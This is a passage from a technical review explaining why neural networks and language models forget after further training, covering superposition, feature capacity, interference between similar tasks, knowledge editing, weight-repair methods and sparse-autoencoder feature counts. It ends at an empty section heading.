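Masip and colleagues write the average as the difference between two parts. The first is what the readout already predicts when feature i is active, including the effect of other features active at the same time. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the feature's contribution, the average of y fᵢ, which measures how well the feature predicts the correct answer. The direction stops moving when the two parts are equal.

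For example, suppose French has the direction (1, 0) and tennis has (0, 1). The new task is to detect tennis, and its readout starts at (0.6, 0.8). A French text without tennis gets a prediction of 0.6 instead of 0. One gradient step on this text with learning rate η = 0.5 changes the French direction by −0.3 × (0.6, 0.8), to (0.82, −0.24). The French direction is now about 15% shorter, has rotated by 16 degrees and has a dot product of −0.24 with tennis. The old French readout, (1, 0), now gives 0.82 instead of 1.

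The same step changes the new readout to (0.3, 0.8), and the prediction for this text falls to about 0.05. The network could have solved the new task by changing only the readout until French no longer affected the prediction. Gradient descent also changes the French direction because this reduces the error too.

### The best and worst cases

In the best case, the new task never activates the old features. Then fᵢ = 0 on every input, so the update is zero and the old directions do not change.

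Weight decay removes this protection because it shrinks all weights, including those the new task doesn't use. For example, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused direction would shrink to about 37% of its length in 100,000 steps. Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory predicts the same exponential decay for whatever remains of old classes outside the dimensions the new task uses. They point out that weight decay also protects old classes by limiting the growth of the new classes' activations, which could otherwise drown out the old ones.

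Forgetting is worst when the new task activates the old features but uses them differently. If a feature predicted "yes" in the old task and "no" in the new one, the error is large and the feature's direction moves a long way. A feature can also be active but irrelevant, like French in the tennis task. Masip and colleagues argue that this can damage the feature's capacity even more. Keeping an irrelevant feature readable doesn't help with the new task, while a feature whose meaning is reversed is still useful.

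At each step, feature directions move only along the new readouts, so the number of readouts limits how many dimensions can change. With one readout in d dimensions, the parts of a feature direction in the other d − 1 dimensions stay the same. With p different readouts, as few as d − p dimensions stay the same. In a language model, the output layer alone usually has more readouts than the residual stream has dimensions, so every dimension may change.

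Language models also use the same output layer for old and new material. Masip and colleagues analyse a simple version of this case, in which a classifier has to give every old class a score of zero while it learns new ones. Training then also pushes active features away from the readouts of the old classes. With cross-entropy, the training loss for language models, this push is proportional to the probability that the network still gives the old class, so it becomes weak once the network gives a new class nearly all the probability.

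### Experiments with known features

To test these predictions, Masip and colleagues trained networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions on five tasks in a row. Each feature was active on 10% of inputs, with a random strength between 0 and 1. Each task had five readouts and 100,000 artificial examples. They averaged the results over five training runs.

One study compared two extremes of feature sharing between tasks. In one, each task activated only its own features. In the other, all features could be active in every task, but each task's correct answers depended only on its own features. The networks forgot much more when the features were shared. The vectors representing the old features became shorter and overlapped more, and the old readouts picked up too much from active features that were irrelevant to their task. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of sharing, because switching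 off the other tasks' features also leaves fewer features active on each input, which reduces interference.

Adding readouts made forgetting worse when the tasks shared features. Both overlap and fading increased, as the argument about protected dimensions predicts.

Depth had an even stronger effect. Masip and colleagues inserted extra linear layers before the activation. When the tasks shared features, deeper networks lost nearly all of the old features' capacity. They also forgot somewhat when the tasks used different features, which single-layer networks never did.

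Learning a new task can change old features because features share weights in each layer. In a two-layer network, a feature's direction is its first-layer vector multiplied by the second layer's matrix, so changing that matrix can move every feature's direction, even if the feature is inactive. In the deeper networks trained on separate features, the old directions mostly became longer. The old readouts therefore gave values that were too high, but this damage can be repaired.

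Masip and colleagues conjecture that fading is the more likely result of depth in bad cases, because any single layer can shrink a feature, while preserving its direction requires all layers to change consistently. Fading also seemed to be the main problem in a small vision model they trained on a series of tasks. But the synthetic networks are linear, so they can't show how nonlinear layers affect these losses.

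### Why moderately similar tasks interfere most

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that image classifiers forgot most when the old and new tasks were moderately similar, rather than when the tasks were least alike.

What counts as similar depends on what the network has already learned. A network trained to tell one kind of vehicle from another forgot more when it next learned about animals than when it learned about other vehicles. But a network that first learned two animals and two vehicles, and then learned about other vehicles, forgot the old vehicles more than the old animals. Ramasesh and colleagues say this difference arose because only the second network had needed to represent animals and vehicles differently. In another experiment, they reduced forgetting by adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encouraged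 the network to keep unfamiliar images separate.

The feature-reader model offers an explanation for why forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar. Very different tasks activate different features, so they barely affect each other. Nearly identical tasks use the same features in the same way. Moderately similar tasks share features but use them differently.

Masip and colleagues varied these two aspects of similarity separately. When the tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero. When they shared all features, the networks lost 33% of their original accuracy on old tasks if the features had opposite meanings, 36% if they were irrelevant to the new task, and 21% if they had the same meaning. The difference between 33% and 36% is small, so the main pattern is that forgetting requires shared features and is lower when the tasks use them in the same way.

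They then fitted new linear readouts to find out how much of the loss was repairable:

| Shared features | Meaning in the new task | Accuracy lost, old readouts | Accuracy lost, new readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Irrelevant | 26% | 12% |
| All | Opposite | 33% | 16% |
| All | Same | 21% | Close to 0% |

When the meanings were the same, the feature directions became about 44% longer and the old readouts gave values that were too high, but almost all the information was still there.

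When the meanings were opposite, the features also became longer and their capacities rose, yet new readouts couldn't recover all of the lost accuracy. This is possible because capacity depends on the squares of the overlaps, not their signs. Suppose an old task needs the difference f₁ − f₂. If the two features have opposite directions in one dimension, the activation is this difference. If training then gives them the same direction, the activation becomes f₁ + f₂, and no readout can recover the difference. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in both arrangements. Stable or rising capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that an old ability has survived.

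Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived a formula for forgetting in a linear network that uses the same weights for both tasks. Let a be the similarity of the tasks' input features and b the similarity of the outputs that the network should produce from them, both between 0 and 1. If an untrained network has an error of 1 on the old task, the error after learning the new task is

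a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

| Feature similarity a | Error if outputs have the same meaning (b = 1) | Error if outputs are unrelated (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

With b = 1, forgetting peaks at medium feature similarity, but even the peak is low. With b = 0, forgetting keeps rising with feature similarity, until the error is twice that of an untrained network. The formula gives a peak at intermediate similarity only when b is above about 0.94. Forgetting therefore depends on whether the tasks use the features in the same way, as well as on how much the features overlap, so moderately similar tasks don't always interfere most.

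This kind of forgetting can happen even when a network has room for both tasks. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) found the same peak in forgetting at moderate task similarity in a network with two neurons and two tasks that needed only one neuron each. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) showed how the peak arises. For an unrelated new task, the network mostly uses the spare neuron, and for a nearly identical one it reuses the old neuron with little change. For a moderately similar task, it partly retrains the old neuron and uses the spare one for the rest, which damages the old ability.

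### Strength and overlap

These models explain how a new task can damage a feature but not which features are most at risk when a network learns many tasks. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a nonlinear network in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. An untrained random network, the generator, turned each list of feature values into a signal of 2,000 numbers, which was the input to the network they studied. A second fixed network assigned each list to one of 25 classes.

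The trained network received only the signal as input. Its encoder compressed the signal into an activation with fewer dimensions than the number of features in a single task, and a classifier predicted the class from that activation. Each task had its own set of features, and in two of the settings a total of 50 features had to fit into 9 or 5 dimensions. The network also trained on stored examples from earlier tasks, a method called replay.

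To find the direction wᵢ of a feature, Wasilewski and colleagues activated that feature alone in the generator and recorded the encoder's output. Because both networks are nonlinear, a feature may contribute something different when others are active too. The researchers used the direction to define two quantities:

- Representation strength R is the length of wᵢ.
- Superposition strength S is the sum of (wⱼ · wᵢ/R)² over all other features j. It measures how strongly the other features extend along the direction of feature i.

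These two quantities determine feature capacity. In the definition of capacity, the feature's overlap with itself is R⁴, and its squared overlaps with all other features add up to R²S, so

Cᵢ = R⁴ / (R⁴ + R²S) = R² / (R² + S)

With S = 1, a strong feature with R = 2 has a capacity of 4/5 = 0.8, while a weak one with R = 0.5 has a capacity of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If S rises to 4, the strong feature still has a capacity of 0.5. A weak feature with a lot of overlap is therefore the same as a low-capacity feature. Most features here must have low capacity, because 50 features in 9 dimensions can't have an average capacity above 0.18.

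### Which features fade

Wasilewski and colleagues measured retention as the rate at which R changes. More superposition didn't always mean more forgetting. Features that were weak and overlapped heavily with others lost strength fastest, but strong features were much more stable, even with high overlap. Overlap also did less harm to features the network had first seen long ago than to recent ones.

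Features with little capacity were the most at risk. But a feature with R = 2 and S = 16 has the same capacity, 0.2, as one with R = 0.5 and S = 1. If only capacity mattered, both would be equally vulnerable, but the researchers did not test this. The update rule does not imply equal vulnerability either, because the change in a feature direction depends on the feature's activity and the prediction error. However, a change of a given size is proportionally larger for a short direction than for a long one.

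The finding comes from an equation the researchers fitted to the training data. It uses R, S and the time since the feature first appeared to predict the change in R. Their method, SINDy, chooses a few terms from a long list, here polynomials up to degree 10. The chosen terms varied from run to run, though the researchers report that the main pattern did not. High-degree polynomials are often unreliable at the edges of the data, where the weakest and most overlapped features would be.

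A change in R does not necessarily mean a change in ability. A feature can become shorter while the classifier adjusts to compensate, or it can keep its length but rotate away from its old readout. Wasilewski and colleagues say they have not yet linked retention to accuracy on old tasks.

### Dips at task boundaries

Superposition strength generally rose across the tasks but dropped briefly whenever a new one began. Wasilewski and colleagues interpret the drop as a rapid rearrangement of the directions to make room for new features. Sparser features had higher superposition strength and tended to have longer directions.

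Some of this change in S may come from the lengths of the feature directions rather than the angles between them. Doubling every length makes S four times as large without changing any angle. A dip in S could therefore mean that the other features briefly became shorter, and part of the rise could mean that they grew longer. Capacity doesn't have this problem, because R² also becomes four times as large when all lengths double, so R²/(R² + S) stays the same. Plotting capacity over time would show how much the arrangement changed at each boundary.

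The researchers also measured how many dimensions each task used. The usual rank of a matrix counts a dimension fully even if the activations barely vary along it, so they used the effective rank:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank is calculated from the singular values of a matrix containing a task's feature directions. These values measure how far the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes, and each pᵢ is one singular value divided by their sum. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, but if one is nine times as large as the other, it is only about 1.4.

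Tasks with sparser features had a higher effective rank, even though their individual features had higher superposition strength. Both can hold because feature directions can spread over all available dimensions and still overlap if they outnumber the dimensions. Effective rank fell slightly at task boundaries and then recovered.

A high effective rank doesn't show that the network has learned or remembered a task. Before the network trained on a new task, the task's effective rank was already similar to that of earlier tasks. The encoder apparently spreads unfamiliar inputs over about as many dimensions as familiar ones.

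### The effect of replay

In the experiments by Wasilewski and colleagues, the tasks used separate features, which is the best case in the feature-reader model, but the old features still changed. One reason is that the generator mixes all features into the same 2,000 numbers, so old and new tasks use the same encoder weights. Another is that replay activates the old features while the network learns the new task. All the experiments used replay, so they can't separate these two causes.

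Replaying old examples probably also reduced the losses. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that even a small store of old examples kept old classes separable in the activations of image classifiers. But the output layer remained less accurate than the activations allowed until the network replayed nearly all the old data. A few stored examples leave many possible boundaries between two classes, and most of these fit the stored images but not the rest of the class.

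## Do language models forget because they run out of room or because new material overlaps with old?

Small networks can lose an old task while they still have unused neurons, so forgetting alone does not show that a network is full. Language models often get worse at old material after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. They may have run out of room, or the new material may have disturbed old material that the model represents in a similar way. A model may also still hold the old knowledge but no longer produce it when asked.

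| Explanation | What gets worse | What increases the loss | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity | Old material of every kind | More new information | A larger model |
| Overlap | Old items that resemble the new ones | More new items, closer resemblance | Training that holds old answers fixed |
| Changed behaviour | The answers, while the knowledge stays intact | New data that all push the output the same way | A different prompt, or reversing the change |

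### How much a model can store

Researchers measure a whole model's storage in bits per parameter, which is different from the number of directions that fit in a layer. One bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a choice among 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits. A new fact may not need a new direction. If a model already has features for a person and a company, it can learn that the person works there by connecting those features, but the connection still takes up bits in the weights.

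In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random sequences. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorised them. As the datasets grew, the memorised amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found about 2 bits per parameter with invented biographies, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

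The figure depends on the set-up and on how often a model sees each fact. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small transformers stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter when they had to memorise random labels. LoRA is a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.0 bits per added parameter in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times.

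A recent result that seems to break this pattern is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter once the embedding table is counted. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times. The width needed to memorise every fact grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, but the embedding table, which has one vector per entity, grew much faster. For M facts about a proportional number of entities, the information to store and the size of the table both grow as M log M.

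### Models with no room left

At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 6 million parameters can store at most 3 megabytes. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, or 17,000 tokens per parameter. They tried several proportions of the two languages, and none gave a low loss on both.

They then fine-tuned two models on Spanish, one previously trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and the other on only 20. To preserve the models' English, they used replay with text that each model had generated before fine-tuning, and penalized any change in its next-token probabilities on that text. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The model with less training improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other got worse at English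 whenever it improved at Spanish, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two.

This experiment is the best evidence that a language model can forget because it runs out of room. Training on both languages together from the start also failed to find weights that suit both, so the failure wasn't specific to fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had too few weights or layers that were too narrow, because a model this small has both limits.

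The number of training tokens per parameter is only a rough guide to how full a model is. At a loss of 3.2 nats per token, which is typical of these small models, about 4.6 bits of each token remain unpredicted. Even 20 tokens per parameter therefore contain about 90 bits per parameter that the model could memorise, far more than it can hold. The model still has room after this short training because it stores little of a text that appears only once.

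Most of the forgetting in these experiments did not come from a lack of room, because replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training on new ones, removed it. Marek and colleagues taught a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Each new task wiped out the earlier ones under ordinary training, but the model kept all four when it replayed examples it had generated itself.

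Replay also worked in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The model's original training data are not public, so they generated replay text by giving the model only the start-of-text marker and letting it continue. The results included medical abstracts, Python code and a history of Cinderella. Penalising changes on such text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The same penalty worked equally well on text from another model's training data. But ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn it too.

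A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but a model then needed proportionally more steps to learn the new material. With replay, it could learn quickly and still forget little. A model with 205 million parameters learned less mathematics and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Outside the Llama test, most of these models had at most 46 million parameters. Marek and colleagues also used each model's size and training as stand-ins for how much information it held, instead of measuring that amount.

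### Similar names and random names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated the effect of the amount of new material from the effect of its similarity to the old. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and first confirmed that new facts caused the forgetting. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it had reliably known. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

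Next they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on old facts by 39 points. With random identifiers, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

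Intermediate versions, with 10,000 facts each, gave intermediate losses:

| Names of the new places | Cosine similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Pieces of real names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Pieces of real names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

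Lack of room cannot explain these differences, because the model had to store the same number of country assignments in each case. The assignments also needed only a small fraction of the model's capacity. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million assignments take about 8 million bits, while the model can hold 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter.

The results also count against the simple behavioural explanation that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer every question whether or not it knows the answer, because all the versions would have taught that habit equally. A smaller effect of capacity is harder to rule out, because nobody measured how full the model was beforehand. Random identifiers might also have displaced rarer facts, which the test would have missed because it covered only facts the model knew very well.

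Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple memory model. Each subject has a vector called a key, and the memory links keys to answers. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old subject by

η × (push towards the new answer) × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate. This is the same arithmetic as in the example of chimpanzees and gorillas. If the pushes are otherwise random, M new facts produce a total disturbance of about

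η √(M × mean squared overlap / d)

The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance is larger than the right answer's lead over the next-best answer. More facts and more overlap increase the disturbance, and a greater width d reduces it.

The formula orders the damage correctly within each experiment, but not across experiments if the table's cosines are used as overlaps. A million random identifiers would then have about 40 times the accumulated squared overlap of 10,000 name-like places, yet they did less damage. The raw cosine must include some harmless similarity, perhaps a component that all places share. Pieces of real names also contain the same tokens as real names, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from spelling and how much from meaning.

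Penalising changes to the model's outputs prevented most of the damage. In the experiment with 8,000 new facts, Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for departing from the answer probabilities of a copy saved after the first pass through the known facts. The loss on old facts fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new ones. Penalising changes to the weights did not help. With 10,000 name-like places, the loss stayed near 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to impair learning. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model then learned hardly any new ones.

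### Edits that reach other facts

Knowledge editing changes single facts by adjusting an MLP layer directly, without further training. After dozens or hundreds of edits, the standard methods often ruin a model. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived what a series of edits does to a fact that nobody meant to change. If edit i changes the output for its own subject by δᵢ, the output for subject j changes by

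Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

The matrix C describes how the keys vary together, and its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share. An edit leaves the other fact unchanged when p = 0 and changes both facts equally when p = 1.

They measured p for all pairs among 128 facts in models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very high. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed Bukovsky's. The pair "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a value of 1.00.

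Hu and colleagues take these pairs as evidence that the model ties related facts together, but the subjects' shared endings may be a simpler explanation. The two surnames end the same way, as do the two version numbers, and editing methods usually read a subject at its last token. In GPT-J, the first MLP layer receives only the current token because it runs in parallel with the attention layer, so two subjects with the same last token would have identical keys there, whatever their meaning.

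Overlap also generally weakens as models grow. In larger models, the distribution of p has a higher kurtosis and is more concentrated around zero. Geometry alone would cause some of this decline, as with token embeddings, but particular pairs still had high values in the larger models.

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. Kaplan and colleagues later changed the overlap between keys deliberately and found that forgetting changed with it, which supports the role of overlap. But their experiments also show that heavy losses can be avoided even when keys overlap. The editing formula changes the weights in one fixed way, while training with a penalty on the outputs can search for a change that does less harm.

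### A theory of merging features

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, offer a more ambitious account based on superposition. They suggest that varied pretraining text keeps feature directions nearly at right angles because any two features are rarely active together. Fine-tuning on narrow data repeatedly activates the same few features, and the model merges them into one direction, as toy networks do with features that usually occur together. When general text later activates only one of the merged features, the others appear active too, and this error can change the predicted token.

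Several steps in this argument are doubtful, including the assumption that inputs with a single active feature dominate the pretraining loss. If features activate independently and an average of k are active at once, the share of inputs with exactly one active feature is about k e^(−k), or 0.05% for k = 10 and about 10⁻²⁰ for k = 50. Sparse autoencoders are usually set to have about 10 or more active latents, so the assumption is probably far from true.

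The theory also assigns each feature its own row in a hypothetical weight matrix, so changing one row moves only one feature. Real weights each affect many features, as the toy experiments on forgetting showed. In the theory's equations, merging two features is better than placing them at right angles only because merging reduces their interference with other active features. Narrow data leave most of a model's other features inactive, so merging has less benefit.

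Chen and colleagues counted how often fine-tuning moved the model's final activation across the boundary between the correct token and a competitor. They did not observe features merging. AEGIS, a new training loss, produced 26% to 35% fewer new crossings than the average of the other methods. Some of the counts are hard to reconcile. On a mathematics task, the original model had 18.6 million crossings, and ordinary fine-tuning added 2.3 million and removed 5.7 million, which should leave about 15 million. The reported total is 4.4 million, perhaps because the set of competing tokens differed.

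AEGIS produced modest practical gains. After fine-tuning on the same task, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on 44 general tests was 68.3% with AEGIS and 66.8% without it. Mistral-7B's was 42.9% with AEGIS and 39.1% without it. AEGIS penalises changes in the model's output on a varied set of general examples, similar to replay with a KL penalty, so it would probably help whether or not features merge.

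### Forgetting that reverses itself

In earlier work, a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples restored abilities that models seemed to have lost. Researchers call such apparent loss spurious forgetting. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where recovery required neither. They trained a transformer on invented biographies of people in two groups, A and B. Each group's cities, employers and other answers came from a separate half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

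Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although nobody in group A appeared in the training data, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start.

Suppose the right answer to an old question is Boston, which is in A's half and scores 5, while every other city scores 3. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every city in B's half, those cities score 7 and the model answers wrongly. Boston still has the highest score in A's half, and subtracting the 4 restores the right answer. Palit and colleagues did the equivalent in their transformer by removing the average change in the scores of the old facts. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained.

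All the old facts move together because their keys share a component, for instance from the common wording of the questions. Early in fine-tuning, the new facts all push the output towards the same half, and the shared component passes this push on to every old fact. The recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales the activation to a fixed length. A large common shift leaves less of this length for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reduces it. Changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. In a small model without normalisation, the old facts never recovered.

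The shared component could also explain why random identifiers did so little harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B even though their cosine similarity to real cities was 0.45. If the new places belonged to many different countries, the pushes along the shared component would mostly have cancelled out.

Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Recall of the old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, but not when they were about real products and their makers. The kind of product helps predict the kind of maker, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. The researchers then removed the largest component of the change to each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts in both cases. Removing a random component of the same size did nothing. The edit also lowered recall of the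 new facts, but the edited model still recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same level of recall for new facts. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

### Repair without retraining

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired broader abilities that fine-tuning had damaged in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model separately on seven tasks and gave every resulting model nine unrelated tests. Of the 126 results, 30 were at least 3 points worse than before fine-tuning and 55 were at least 3 points better. After training on medical questions, Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. A model that had run out of room should lose a little of everything, so this uneven damage points to a different cause.

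Their method splits the change in each weight matrix into components. For a square matrix, it discards every component smaller than about 2.9 times the median size and adds the rest to the original weights. It needs no data or further training. On average it recovered 81% of the lost accuracy and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. In the mathematics example, accuracy returned to about 82%. The method also restored some safety behaviour. Training Llama on a language puzzle had lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 88% to 75.5%, and the method raised it to 84%.

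This shows that the models could have learned the new tasks with much less damage. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76% of the losses, though it gave up more of the incidental improvements. Neither result proves that the fine-tuned models still held the lost abilities, because both methods use the original weights, which contain them. The evidence that knowledge remained is stronger in OLMo 2 1B, where removing one component per matrix can hardly have put many separate facts back.

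The two repairs are hard to reconcile because Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the largest component of each change, while Abro and Tahir kept the largest components and removed the small ones. Learning thousands of similarly worded facts may cause damage in different places from learning a task such as answering medical questions. Alternatively, the small components may correspond to the slow, fact-specific decline. Applying both edits to the same model would help decide between these explanations.

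### Which explanation fits which case

Lack of room best explains forgetting in very small models trained on enormous amounts of text. Larger models forgot a lot after learning a small amount of new information that resembled the old, but almost nothing when it didn't, which points to overlap. When the new answers are all of one kind, a change in behaviour accounts for much of the early loss. This change also involves overlap, because it affects the old facts through a component that their keys share with the keys of the new facts. Overlap can therefore hide facts as well as erode them, and testing accuracy only once can't distinguish the two.

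The hardest models to classify are the small ones that companies train to be cheap to run, some on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. They may be close to full, but they are much larger than the models in which Marek and colleagues demonstrated the limit. Replay is a practical way to check whether a model has room. If the model can learn the new material while a strong penalty holds its old outputs in place, it had room. A failure is less conclusive, since the training may have been too short or the penalty may have prevented harmless changes.

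## How do sparse methods count features and show what is retained?

Scores on old tasks show that a model has forgotten something, but not which of its features have changed. To find out, researchers need a list of the model's features, and the closest thing they have is the set of latents that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. They use these latents to estimate how many features a layer holds, to track individual features through further training and, more recently, to protect old features while a model learns something new.

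### Why dictionary size is not a count

Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, the full set of its latents, in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of three sizes on the middle of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model with the Golden Gate Bridge direction. They planned the training around the compute available. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and in test runs the best number of latents rose roughly as a power of the available compute. This calculation gives the number of latents that can be trained well with a given amount of compute, which may differ from the number of features in the model.

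| Latents in the dictionary | Never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The last column probably undercounts Sonnet's features. The number of active latents more than quadrupled between the second SAE and the third, with no sign of levelling off. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed a larger dictionary to get their own latents, so a still larger one would probably have added more. The unused latents may reflect imperfect training rather than a shortage of features, since they expected better training to leave fewer unused. A latent for something that appears less than once in 10 million tokens could also look unused in this sample. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, and the remainder may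 contain features that none of these numbers include.

### A count based on entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that gives little weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide it by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

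exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. The count uses the same formula as the effective rank in the experiments on forgetting, but with latents in place of singular values. The effective rank cannot exceed d, because a matrix with d rows has at most d nonzero singular values, but the count can, because d does not limit the number of latents. Bereska and colleagues divide the count by the number of neurons (or dimensions) in the layer and treat a result above 1 as superposition.

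Four latents in a layer with two neurons give the following results:

| Shares of total activity | Effective features | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

Bereska and colleagues interpret the count as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this isn't true of linear readouts. The count in the third row is 2.6, yet a layer with three neurons can't fit four directions at right angles to each other, so some of the features would have to overlap. A result below 1 therefore doesn't rule out superposition.

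The method was tested on 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and five dimensions, trained at many levels of sparsity. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 40 latents were then trained on their activations, and the resulting counts correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the toy models' weights. The method can therefore tell toy networks with more superposition from those with less, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the counts are accurate.

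The count also depends on the SAE's training settings. In a network with 64 neurons, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the number of neurons, if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept growing because the SAE split single features into finer and finer parts. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing counts only between SAEs with the same settings.

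Several of their results fit the theory of superposition. Small transformers used about 12 effective features to reverse short sequences and about 10 to sort them. When the researchers gave these networks fewer dimensions, the count fell with the number of dimensions until performance collapsed, and it never exceeded one feature per dimension. The theory predicts this if these tasks need most of their features on every input, because features must be sparse to share dimensions. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, lowered the count by up to half, perhaps because each feature then needs several neurons as backup.

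In the language model Pythia-70M, the count was highest in an early MLP layer. About 21,000 latents were active there, which the formula reduced to 5,600 effective features. Elsewhere the same paper gives about 10,000 for this layer, or 20 per dimension. Even the lower figure is about 11 per dimension. (Whether an SAE would report similar numbers for a network that has learned nothing is a question for the next section.)

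Bereska and colleagues also tested whether training on perturbed inputs reduces superposition in image classifiers, as it did in the toy models of Gorton and Lewis. The result depended on the task and the size of the network. The number of effective features fell by up to 60% with ten classes but as much as doubled with two. One-layer networks with 8 neurons lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper classifier, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. The rise disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

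They conclude that networks with room to spare add features that help them resist perturbations, while networks short of room drop features. This is consistent with the link between overlap and vulnerability, because a wide network can hold more features without more overlap. The measured count can also rise without any new features if existing ones become more equally active, as happens between the third row of the table and the first.

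### Following a feature through training

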